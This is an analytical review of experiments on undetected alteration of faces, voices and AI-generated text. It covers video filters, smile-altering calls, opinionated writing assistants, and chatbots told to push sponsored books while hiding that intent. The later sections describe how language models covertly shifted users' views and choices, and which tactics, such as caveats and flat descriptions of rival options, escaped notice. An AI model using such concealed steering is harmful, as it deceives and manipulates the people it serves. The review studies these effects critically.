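Herring and colleagues conclude that filters can make donations more likely, especially if they make someone look more trustworthy. Their main evidence is that people's odds of being willing to donate were about 30% higher for each extra point of trustworthiness they gave the man. But this correlation may arise because generous viewers are more inclined both to trust a stranger and to give him money. The filters also did not significantly change how trustworthy he seemed, so the correlation cannot show that the filters would have raised more money.

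The results for the woman are even harder to interpret because her "low" version had also been edited. The researchers had given her lower eyebrows, smaller eyes and a downturned mouth, originally to make her look untrustworthy. Participants nevertheless rated this version about 0.31 SD more trustworthy than the medium one. Men were less willing than women to donate to her most enhanced version, which suggests that a filter's effect can depend on the viewer.

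Herring and colleagues use ratings of how natural the student looked to infer that the filters mainly went undetected. But a viewer can spot a filter and still think the face looks natural, or find an unedited face odd. The man's filtered versions were rated about as natural as his original. The woman's medium version was rated about 0.38 SD less natural than her "low" version, but both had filters, so this doesn't show whether people could tell a filtered face from an unfiltered one.

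Participants in the study promised donations but paid nothing. The researchers dropped people who promised more than $500 as outliers, which suggests how loosely such promises can relate to what people would spend. A better test would give participants a small sum, let them keep whatever they didn't donate, and randomly assign them to different strengths of the same filter. A separate group could try to pick out the filtered videos, giving a d′ for each strength. If donations rose at a strength where d′ was close to zero, the evaluator would have good evidence that a barely detectable edit had affected a real decision.

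### Filters and avatars on video calls

Enhancement can also reduce trust. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,000 Americans, on features that Microsoft Teams already offers. Participants watched six clips of about 40 seconds in which people told true or false stories about someone they knew. Some clips showed the original video, some had smoother skin, adjusted lighting and a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar.

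In one experiment, each participant saw only one kind of clip, and in the other, each saw two clips of every kind. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "moderately trustworthy".

| What each participant saw | Original video | Retouching and virtual background | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of clip | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.485 |
| A mixture of all three | 0.499 | 0.477 | 0.419 |

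Avatars caused most of the loss of trust. They lowered trust by about 0.10 SD when participants saw only avatars, and by about 0.30 SD when participants could compare them with real faces. Retouching had no significant effect on trust in the first experiment and lowered it by about 0.08 SD in the second.

Retouching may still matter when people don't see a mixture. The first experiment's margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the second. The difference between the two experiments was not significant for retouching, but it was clear for avatars.

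The avatars were easy to notice. People who had seen six reported an average of 5.78, and some participants in the mixed experiment described them as "weird" or "not a real person". The avatars' effect is therefore evidence about a visible change, not covert influence.

It is less clear whether viewers noticed the retouching. At the end, the researchers asked whether anything in the videos had seemed unusual or artificial. Comments about the retouched clips were less common, but some people mentioned a blurred background, a border around the speaker or lighting that looked edited. The researchers did not report how many people did, or test whether viewers could tell retouched clips from originals. They also applied the virtual background and skin smoothing together, so a badly cut-out head may have lowered trust more than the retouching did.

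These results don't contradict the increase that Gulati and colleagues found. The filter in that study reshaped faces to make them more attractive, and people judged still photographs with no other information. The Teams features mainly changed skin, lighting and background, and viewers could also hear the speaker's voice and story. Neither experiment tested altering someone's smile during a live conversation, which raises different questions.

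Navajas Fernández and colleagues also asked participants whether each speaker was lying, and offered a $2 bonus for judging at least five of the six clips correctly. In the mixed experiment, participants believed 59.7% of speakers in the original clips, 57.6% in the retouched ones and 57.7% of the avatars, but these differences were not significant. Their accuracy was between about 51% and 54% in all conditions, and guessing would give 50%.

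People rated avatars as much less trustworthy but believed them about as often. The researchers could reliably detect only changes of about three to five percentage points or more, so smaller effects on belief remain possible. Even so, a drop in trust ratings alone does not show that people would act differently.

### Candidates who look like the voter

The blended portraits of Bailenson and colleagues influenced people through resemblance rather than beauty. In one experiment, during the 2006 race for governor of Florida between Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, they blended the candidates' faces with either the participant's own face or another voter's. Participants preferred the candidate who resembled them. Blending in another voter's face gives a better comparison than an untouched portrait, because blending any two faces tends to smooth the skin and even out the features, which could make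 a candidate more attractive to everyone.

The effect depended on what other information voters had. A week before the 2004 presidential election, the researchers ran a test with George W. Bush and John Kerry, whom voters already knew well. Resemblance did not affect strong partisans, but weak partisans and independents leaned towards the candidate whose face had some of their own features. In a third experiment, with possible candidates for 2008, party and policy mattered more than resemblance, which made a difference mainly for less familiar politicians.

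This is some of the best evidence that an unnoticed alteration to a face can influence a political judgement. The researchers compared randomly assigned versions, and the people swayed by the blended portraits reportedly could not tell that they were blends. The alteration may still have been perceptible, since a voter who knew what to look for might have recognised her own features.

The experiments measured preferences stated in a survey, not actual votes. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* argues that the findings also show important limits on how much a candidate's appearance can influence an election, and the results for strong partisans support this. Blending would be most likely to matter in a close race between little-known candidates, but a campaign would need a photograph of each voter it wanted to influence, and those voters would probably also see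 the candidate's real face elsewhere.

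## What happens when smiles and voices are altered during live conversation?

The filters in those experiments changed photographs and clips that people viewed later, but software can also change faces during a video call, so that each person reacts to an expression the other did not quite make. In a small speed-dating experiment, altered smiles affected how much people wanted to meet again. In other studies, people's feelings shifted when they heard their own voices through headphones with the tone changed by software. The evidence that these alterations had effects is stronger than the evidence that nobody noticed them.

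### How software changes a face mid-conversation

In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) used DuckSoup, a video-call platform they had built, which alters the picture from one person's webcam before sending it to the other person. To change a smile, the software finds features such as the mouth, moves them according to a preset model, and recreates the textures and colours so that the face looks natural. Neither person sees their own altered face, and the researchers keep recordings of the original and altered versions. Arias Sarah writes on *Arias lab*, a University of Glasgow web page, that the platform can also alter voices, for example by strengthening their intonation.

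In the dating experiment, the software made a person appear to smile slightly more or less, by a constant amount throughout the call, whether they were listening, talking or already grinning.

Recordings of ordinary dates can show that people who smiled more were better liked, but not whether the smiles caused the liking or people smiled because the date was going well. A researcher can hire an actor to smile on cue, but then the conversation is no longer free. With DuckSoup, two strangers can talk about anything they like while the experimenter decides whose smile to increase, regardless of how well they are getting on.

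People still respond freely to each other after the alteration. A man who sees a warmer face may tell more jokes, and his date may then really smile more. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the alteration together with the reactions it causes.

### Sixty speed dates

Arias-Sarah and colleagues recruited 31 single heterosexual people with an average age of 22. Each went on four-minute video dates with up to four people, for a total of 60 dates. The software raised both smiles on one date, lowered both on another, and on the remaining two raised one person's smile while lowering the other's. Participants learned about the alterations only at the end of the experiment.

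Before each date, participants saw a photograph of their partner and answered four questions on seven-point scales. They answered the same questions again after the date, and the researchers analysed the change. Some people like everyone and some are liked by everyone, so the researchers split each rating into parts:

A's rating of B = overall average + A's usual generosity + B's usual appeal + what is particular to A and B + error

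They then tested whether the alterations affected the part specific to each pair. The table gives the p-values, which show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| What participants rated | Raising or lowering the partner's smile | Raising or lowering their own smile | Altering both smiles in the same or opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the partner wants to meet again | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
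| How much they want to meet the partner again | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| How good the conversation was | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |
| How much the partner smiled | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

When the software increased a partner's smile, participants rated the partner's interest in seeing them again about a third of a point higher. Their own wish for a second date depended more on whether the software altered both smiles in the same way. That wish was strongest when the software increased both smiles, at more than 0.55 standard deviations (SD) above its level on dates where the alterations differed.

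Participants also rated conversations more highly when the software lowered both smiles than when it raised one and lowered the other, so more smiling was not always better. The software altered every date, which left no ordinary conversations for comparison. We therefore can't tell whether matching smiles made dates better or mismatched smiles made them worse.

Changes to a participant's own face affected that participant even though only the partner could see them. The effect must have come back through something the partner did, possibly a change in voice. When the software made a woman appear to smile more, the man talking to her spoke with higher formants, which are resonances that depend partly on the shape of the mouth. His first formant rose by about 46 hertz and his third by about 43. Women's voices showed no such change, and nobody's pitch changed significantly.

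Copied smiles are a less likely explanation, because the researchers found no evidence that people mimicked the altered expressions. Partners' happy expressions were most synchronised when the software lowered both smiles. The software changed only the average level of people's smiles and never aligned their timing, although Science News wrote that "timing was everything" in *Smiles tweaked by AI can boost attraction, a speed-dating study shows*.

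### What 31 people can show

The table contains 12 tests. If the alterations had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.004. The p-values for the effects of matching on attraction and conversation quality fall below this threshold. The p-value for the effect on belief in the partner's interest does not, and neither do those for the changes in men's voices, which were 0.02 and 0.03 in a further set of tests. The researchers had also predicted that raising both smiles would improve attraction and conversation quality, so the attraction result, at least, did not come from searching through many outcomes.

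Even these results may be weaker than they look, because the 120 ratings come from only 60 dates and are not independent. Whether the alterations match is the same for both people on a date, and a good conversation tends to raise both of their ratings. The researchers' model, as they describe it, allowed for differences between participants but not for this overlap.

The size of the effects is more doubtful. The researchers chose their sample to detect a medium effect of 0.5 SD. With 31 people, a difference between two kinds of date had to be about that large to pass their corrected significance threshold for pairwise comparisons, so any effect that passed was bound to look large. In the experiments on Microsoft Teams filters, which had 2,000 participants, even a cartoon avatar lowered trust by no more than about 0.3 SD. A larger repeat of the dating study would probably find a smaller effect.

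Participants did not report significantly more smiling from partners whose smiles the software had increased. Face-analysis software confirmed that the alteration had worked, so it may have influenced people without their noticing a bigger smile. But that inference relies on the faulty comparison, described earlier, between a significant result and a non-significant one. The sample was large enough to reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so the study could easily have missed a small change in perceived smiling.

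### Did nobody notice?

Arias-Sarah and colleagues write that participants "remained totally unaware" of the alteration, and the University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024) repeats the claim. The claim is based on participants' comments and a funnelled debriefing with three questions. The researchers first asked how the sound and picture compared with services such as Skype, then whether the set-up had affected the impressions people formed of each other. Finally, they explained that the software had altered smiles for some randomly chosen participants, and asked participants how likely it was that they were in that group, on a scale from sure that there was a manipulation to sure that there was none.

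Suppose none of the 31 reported the change. If a share r of people like them would report it, the chance of no reports is (1 − r)³¹. This falls to 5% when r is about 9%, so the data are compatible with a detection rate of up to about 9% (a one-sided 95% bound). On a service with a million users, up to about 90,000 people could detect the change.

The bound covers only what people would say in this debriefing. The last question described the alteration as "quite realistic and not easy to detect", which gave participants with a vague suspicion a good reason to answer "I don't know". The study also had no group with unaltered partners to show how many people would suspect editing anyway. The daters were strangers, and a friend or colleague who knew someone's usual smile might have spotted the difference.

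Before each conversation, the experimenter adjusted the software until its effect was "subtle but visible" on the participants' faces. The alteration may therefore have gone unnoticed, but it was not subliminal. The saved recordings would allow a forced-choice test, in which new viewers try to pick the altered version of each clip. Testing people in live calls would be slower. Detecting the faint ability discussed earlier, a d′ of 0.25, would take about 620 judgements, or 310 calls with the software randomly on or off if both people in each call give a judgement.

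### Avatars with bigger smiles

An earlier experiment did include unaltered smiles. Oh, Bailenson and colleagues (2016), in *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, had pairs of same-gender strangers talk through cartoon-like avatars that copied their facial movements. In some pairs, the software multiplied the strength of both people's smiles by 1.5. Unlike the constant shift in the dating study, this left an avatar neutral when its owner wasn't smiling. A pilot study had tried a multiplier of 1.2, but people found the result too similar to a normal smile.

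The pairs played a guessing game and then had ten minutes to get to know each other. After exclusions, the main analysis compared 46 people who saw enhanced smiles with 50 who saw normal ones.

| Measure | Normal smiles | Enhanced smiles | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the partner's avatar smiled (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 6.43 | Yes |
| Realism of the avatar's mouth movements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.52 | No |
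| Own positive feelings (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.95 | Yes |
| Sense of being with the partner (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.95 | Yes |
| Liking for the partner (1 to 7) | 5.48 | 5.80 | No (p = 0.06) |
| Minutes before switching to a face-to-face talk | 4.47 | 4.97 | No |

Unlike the daters, these participants clearly saw more smiling, by about 1 SD. They found the avatars no less realistic. The p-value for realism, 0.38, implies a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points, so the enhancement is unlikely to have reduced perceived realism by more than about 0.4 points. Positive feelings and the sense of being with the partner each increased by about half an SD. People with enhanced smiles also used more positive words to describe the experience, but they didn't choose to spend significantly longer with the avatars.

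A third group had avatars whose mouths only opened and closed, with a slight fixed smile. These people felt about as positive, and about as close to their partners, as those whose avatars copied their real smiles. Transmitting real smiles made no detectable difference, so it is a little surprising that exaggerating them did.

Oh and colleagues report that more than 90% of participants failed to detect the enhancement. To test awareness, they asked participants what they thought the study was about. Two coders checked the answers for any suspicion of altered expressions, or any remark that the avatar looked happy, and found four such people, all in the enhanced group. The researchers dropped these four, which may have left the groups slightly mismatched. The test could also easily miss someone who thought a smile looked exaggerated but guessed that the study was about guessing games.

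These people knew that their partner's avatar was smiling a lot. What most of them apparently missed was that software had enlarged the smile.

### Hearing one's own voice altered

People know their own voices well, so those ought to be harder to alter without their noticing. Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, tested this by making people's voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid as they spoke. About 100 people took part, according to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*. They rated their emotions before and after reading a short story aloud while hearing themselves through headphones.

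About 14% of participants detected the manipulation. Overall, people's moods moved towards the emotion in the altered voice, so those who heard a happier version of themselves reported feeling more positive. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, also changed. This measure is helpful because people may report what they think a researcher wants to hear, but they can't easily control how much they sweat. However, skin conductance does not distinguish happiness from fear.

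The researchers had introduced the change very slowly, and each person heard a shift in only one direction. Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, made the change easier to detect. They asked 48 people to read out 36 short scenarios, such as receiving good or bad news, and talk about how they would feel. The software either raised the pitch by half a semitone and brightened the sound, lowered the pitch by 0.7 of a semitone and darkened it, or left the voice unchanged. The setting changed after every four scenarios.

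This time 17 of the 48, or 35%, said in the debriefing that something had happened to their voice. Only two of them said the researchers had intentionally manipulated it, and most of the others said it had sometimes been higher or lower. Abrupt switches between settings probably made the alteration easier to notice, although the two studies differed in other ways too.

Among the 31 people who did not detect the change, the happy voice made them expect to feel slightly better, by 0.16 SD. The sad voice had no significant effect on how good or bad they expected to feel, but it made them less sure of their answers. Neither voice significantly changed either rating among those who detected the change. The significant effects therefore appeared only among people who did not notice, whereas the usual worry is that an effect depends on a few people who did. This fits the researchers' theory that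 a voice affects the speaker's feelings only if she believes it is her own. But the groups were defined by who noticed, and people who are better at hearing pitch may differ in other ways, including how easily a voice influences them.

Goupil and colleagues also measured whether people shifted their own pitch, which doesn't depend on what they report. When speakers hear their pitch artificially raised, they often lower it to compensate, and vice versa. Fifteen of the 31 people who had reported nothing showed a shift. The test for each person was lenient, with two comparisons at a 10% threshold, so about six of the 31 would have qualified by chance, but the group as a whole still showed clear compensation. The happy voice improved expected feelings only where people had not shifted their pitch, though that difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

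So someone can sincerely say her voice sounded fine while her speech adjusts to the alteration. That adjustment gives her no reason to take off the headphones, so her report arguably matters more, as it did with retouching.

### Changing how a speaker sounds to others

Commercial services now let people change the apparent gender, age and accent of a voice in real time, according to *VoiceMorph* (2025). A caller could use them to seem older or more local. But recent studies of listeners have mostly used recordings, and the listeners often judge the sound instead of the speaker. In *AccentCanvas* (2026), for example, listeners rated converted speech for naturalness and for how well it matched the requested accent. Those ratings test the software but do not show whether a new accent makes someone seem more competent or honest.

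*Lost in Transcription* (2026) measured how people evaluated speakers in video clips and found no detectable effect of accent. The accents were not very different, though. On a scale where 100 meant a standard American accent, people in a preliminary test gave the supposedly standard version an average of 27 and the other version 18. A service that replaced a strong accent completely might have a much larger effect.

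Live conversation is possible on a large scale when one speaker is an AI. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds about a political topic. The agents all had the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave them a male- or female-sounding voice. This design separates the effect of the voice from the different arguments that men and women might choose. However, the experiment tests a voice that a designer picked, not a covert change to a human caller's voice.

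Changes in timing can influence what listeners hear in ways they don't understand. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of English words such as "peel" and "pill", which differ partly in vowel length. They sped up the early part of a sentence and slowed the part around the final word, which makes the vowel seem longer. With this change, 25 native French speakers recognized "peel" correctly 98% of the time, up from 77%. With the opposite timing, they recognized it 43% of the time.

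Tuttösí and colleagues then built targeted slowing into a speech synthesiser. The slowing helped people understand words, but they did not realise this. They thought speech slowed throughout was clearer, even though they made more mistakes with it. A company that chose between the two by asking customers which was clearer would have picked the worse one.

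## Do people notice when AI-written text or advice steers them?

Readers can see every word of an AI-written text and still miss how it affects their judgement. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate's tax plan. Every sentence in the answer might be true, but the answer as a whole might favour the candidate. It might quote one economist who likes the plan and leave out three who don't, or describe the benefits confidently and the costs with many qualifications. The candidate's campaign might also have paid for the answer. The voter can miss any of this.

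An evaluator can test whether people notice retouching in a portrait by showing it beside the original and asking which one was altered. This test doesn't work for two AI answers about a tax plan, because people can see that the answers differ without noticing that either is slanted, and often neither is an original. To judge which answer is slanted, a voter would need to know what each one left out. Researchers have therefore mostly asked people whether a text seemed balanced and whether it influenced them.

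### Writing assistants with opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. When they stopped typing for about 1.5 seconds, it suggested how to continue the text, and they could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key. Without telling them, the researchers gave half of this group an assistant instructed to argue that social media is good, and the other half one instructed to argue that it is bad.

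The posts moved towards the assistant's side by about 0.5 standard deviations (SD). In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided, an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 SD in the other direction.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes one in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and some read the model's arguments as a fixed list before they began. People who received suggestions ended up nearly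 half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The fixed list had a weaker effect.

The other experiment recorded the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone who typed "In my view" might see a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move.

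Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared the assistant with the fixed list and concluded that the assistant works partly by getting people to write biased views into their own essays. That is plausible, but people read the list only once, before writing, whereas the assistant kept making suggestions while they were looking for something to say. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, inferred their attitudes from it, or found the assistant's arguments easier to remember.

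Roughly 30% of people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. These people are not a random sample, because they chose to refuse the suggestions. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who refused probably started further from its position than the average participant, which would tend to hide a shift rather than create the appearance of one. Williams-Ceci was a little vaguer, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which might describe the average across all participants.

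### What the awareness questions can show

Jakesch and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with two statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree":

- "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced."
- "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument."

Judges rated a sample of the full sentences that the assistant had suggested and found that 86% argued for the intended side. Yet only 10% of people whose views the assistant supported said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people whose views it opposed. More than half of that second group still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. People were evidently more likely to notice a slant against their own opinion. In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

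Both statements combine two ideas. A writer who finds the suggestions one-sided but sensible has no good answer to the statement about balance. In the 2023 experiment, nobody used an unslanted assistant, so we don't know how many people would have called one balanced. If 90% would have, some of the biased assistant's users did notice the slant, but if only 75% would have, the question detects almost nothing.

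The evidence that people failed to recognise the influence is weaker. In 2023, 34% of participants whose views the assistant shared agreed that it had inspired or changed their argument, as did about 20% of those whose views it opposed. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of its influence. But the survey result, 45% against 35%, is a difference between two groups, so it cannot show whether the assistant changed the answers of only one person in ten or moved everyone slightly. The people who denied any influence could all have been right in the first case, but most of them would have been wrong in the second.

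The same problem affects the 2026 result, in which most people denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. An average shift of nearly half a point could come from fewer than half of participants moving one point each. The second experiment recorded attitudes in advance, so an evaluator could check whether the people who denied any influence had moved further towards the assistant's side than the control group had. These people would be a self-selected group, but a clear shift among them would be much better evidence than their denials alone.

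### Why writers feel in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a similarly opinionated assistant. Immediately after each session, the researchers played it back and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point.

Writers usually began with their own ideas, such as friends they had made online, but when a suggestion appeared, they switched from thinking about what to say to deciding whether they agreed with it. Their standard for agreeing was low, and one participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong!" Others rejected a suggestion but then wrote about its topic to argue against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

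This helps explain why people deny being influenced. One writer, when asked directly whether the AI had influenced them, said no, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Writers could reject any sentence or change it later, and they took this as proof that the essay was their own. But they had no control over which ideas the AI suggested and never saw the ones it left out.

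Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. People were assigned an assistant at random, so the assistants caused this difference. The researchers also found that people wrote more about a topic when they had seen more suggestions about it. This is weaker evidence of influence because the model continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get a suggestion about bullying.

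The suggestions took up a good deal of attention. They were on screen for around 110 of the roughly 250 seconds that people with the assistant spent on the essay. On average, these people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those writing unaided.

Bhat and colleagues write in their summary that writers did not notice the AI's influence, but their interviews are more mixed. One participant remarked on how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, and another found a suggestion more negative than they wanted to be. Several acknowledged, while watching a replay of their session, that their essays had changed direction. They may have realised this only then, so a replay could be a useful test of awareness, with the interviewer asking about influence before and after showing it.

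### Do warnings help?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the slant before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The warnings should have helped if people were influenced because they missed the slant.

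That may be too strong, because a warning that helped a little could easily have gone undetected. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people equally among a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, each comparison could reliably detect only reductions of about 0.24 standard deviations or more.

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive to those who were warned that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. Such a warning gives people a specific reason for distrust that fits their existing loyalties. But the model had instructions to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists, so the warning also made people less receptive to arguments that may well have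 been correct.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a faulty AI. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes reduced how much of its bias they picked up. These people could check the AI's recommendation against the image. Someone writing about the death penalty has nothing similar to check a suggestion against, which may be why a warning helped the essay writers less.

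### Sponsored books

Opinions about fracking are hard to score as right or wrong, and people lose nothing by changing them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a choice with a small real stake. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one that they would receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books shown as sponsored, usually without telling the participant. Because this selection was random, sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and people choosing without steering would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

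Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The results did not differ significantly between models.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in the share keeping their book once they knew (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
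| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled it.

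The labels lowered that share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels might have helped considerably. The labelled and concealed conditions also came from a second experiment, which began two weeks after the first ended, so random assignment can't rule out other causes of differences between the two experiments. This is a minor concern for the 20-point gap between open and concealed persuasion, but a more serious one for the 5.7-point gap.

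### How the detection score works

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then picked out the books that they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who had reported no bias scored zero. So, apart from rounding and statistical adjustments,

average detection score = share who reported bias × average accuracy of those who did

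When the chatbot persuaded openly, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and they were right about 80.1% of the books they named. Multiplying the two rates gives 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and they were right about 68.0% of the books they named.

Scoring people who noticed no steering as zero is reasonable because they cannot say what the system was steering them towards. Leaving them out would produce a detection rate of 80% for open persuasion, based only on the minority who noticed it.

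The score does not separate people's ability to detect promotion from their readiness to say yes. If everyone had claimed to see bias and then named a book at random, the average score would have been about 20%, higher than real participants scored against open persuasion. People with a vague suspicion may have said no and scored zero. The score also depends on how people interpret the question. Participants in the labelled condition had received a warning and could see "Sponsored" next to the promoted books, yet they scored only 35.1%. Many presumably knew that the books were sponsored but did not think of this as bias.

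We can partly separate people's ability to notice bias from their readiness to report it by using the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first as a comparison. It described all the books in similar language, so we treat its users' reports of bias as false alarms. Dividing their detection score by their accuracy of 37.6% implies that about 10% of them reported bias. This gives a d′ of roughly 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for concealed persuasion. The same calculation for people's choices gives about 0.9 and 0.4. Open persuasion therefore affected what people chose more than what they reported, but for concealed persuasion the difference is well within the margin of error.

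The experiment shows that most people did not report the concealed steering, but it does not show that their choices were more sensitive to the steering than their reports were. The experiment's figures are rough, because the comparison group also saw sponsored books first, and some people in that group may have been right to report steering. A cleaner test would include a chatbot with no sponsored books and would have all participants, including those who had noticed nothing, guess which books the chatbot had promoted.

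### Strength and concealment

Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with listing sponsored books first, about 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and about 14 more did when it hid its intent. Concealment cut the added influence by about 60% and reports of bias by about a third.

Open persuasion probably steered more people without their noticing than concealed persuasion did, although Salvi and colleagues describe concealed persuasion as the most worrying combination because it works while remaining nearly invisible. Most people did not report open persuasion either. If people who reported bias were as likely to be steered as everyone else, open persuasion changed the choices of about 27 people in every 100 who reported nothing, compared with about 12 for concealed persuasion.

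A company would gain from concealment only if being noticed were expensive. Suppose it earns a fixed amount from each extra sponsored sale and loses a fixed amount for each customer who reports bias. On these figures, hiding the intent pays only if each such customer costs the company more than it earns from about 2.7 extra sales. That is quite possible if customers complain to a regulator or a journalist, but less likely if they do nothing. The experiment also tested only one instruction to conceal. A company that tried many might find one with a better balance of book sales and complaints.

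The transcripts suggest why concealment had a drawback. Salvi and colleagues used AI models to classify how the chatbots described each book, and checked a sample of the classifications against human judgements. They compared the descriptions of sponsored books with those of the other books in the same conversation.

| Feature of the description | Difference with open persuasion | Difference with concealed persuasion |
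|---|---|---|
| Linked the book to the reader's tastes | 65 points more often for sponsored books | 33 points more often |
| Added caveats or warnings | 55 points more often for other books | 38 points more often |
| Was flat and perfunctory | 42 points more often for other books | 8 points more often |
| Length | 67 words longer for sponsored books | 29 words longer |

To hide their persuasion, the chatbots wrote more evenly about all the books. This evenness and other measured differences in language statistically accounted for more than 90% of the gap between open and concealed persuasion in how often people chose a sponsored book.

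Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted that a customer would choose a sponsored book. Customers can't easily spot either technique. Gushing praise for a thriller looks like advertising, but a short, dull description of a different thriller looks like an honest opinion or goes unnoticed. However, the chatbots chose these techniques themselves during each conversation, so customers may have influenced both what the chatbot said and which book they chose. For example, a chatbot might have added more caveats about the other books when a customer already seemed keen on the sponsored one.

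### What changed when people learned the truth

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of people in each condition kept it, and the differences between conditions were not significant. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book hardly changed among people who had used the search page, but fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. With open persuasion, that drop was roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book.

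In Salvi and colleagues' study, more than 60% of people in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, although the catalogue's average price was $7.40. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, arguing that people would readily have swapped their books for cash if the persuasion had produced only shallow compliance. But most people did make that swap. The offer shows that people valued a promoted book no less than one they had found with less steering, but not that they valued either very much.

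The fall after the reveal was also just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. They already knew that some books were sponsored, so they must have been reacting to something else, perhaps to being told that the researchers had been studying manipulation.

### Changing only the tone

Tone is a subtle way to slant a text because it leaves a fact-checker nothing to correct. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a hypothetical change that makes an AI assistant more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. The paper suggests that this could reduce the prominence of people's anger about some injustices more than others, and notes that outsiders can see very little of how companies choose such settings. The concern is reasonable, but a thought experiment cannot show how large the effect would be.

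The bookshop experiment offers some indirect evidence. When the chatbots persuaded openly, their descriptions of sponsored books scored 23 percentile points higher on a measure of confident language than their descriptions of other books, and 7 points lower on a measure of analytical language. When they concealed the persuasion, the gaps shrank to 10 and 2 points. But the chatbots also changed which details they mentioned and sometimes exaggerated a book's reputation, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the confident tone.

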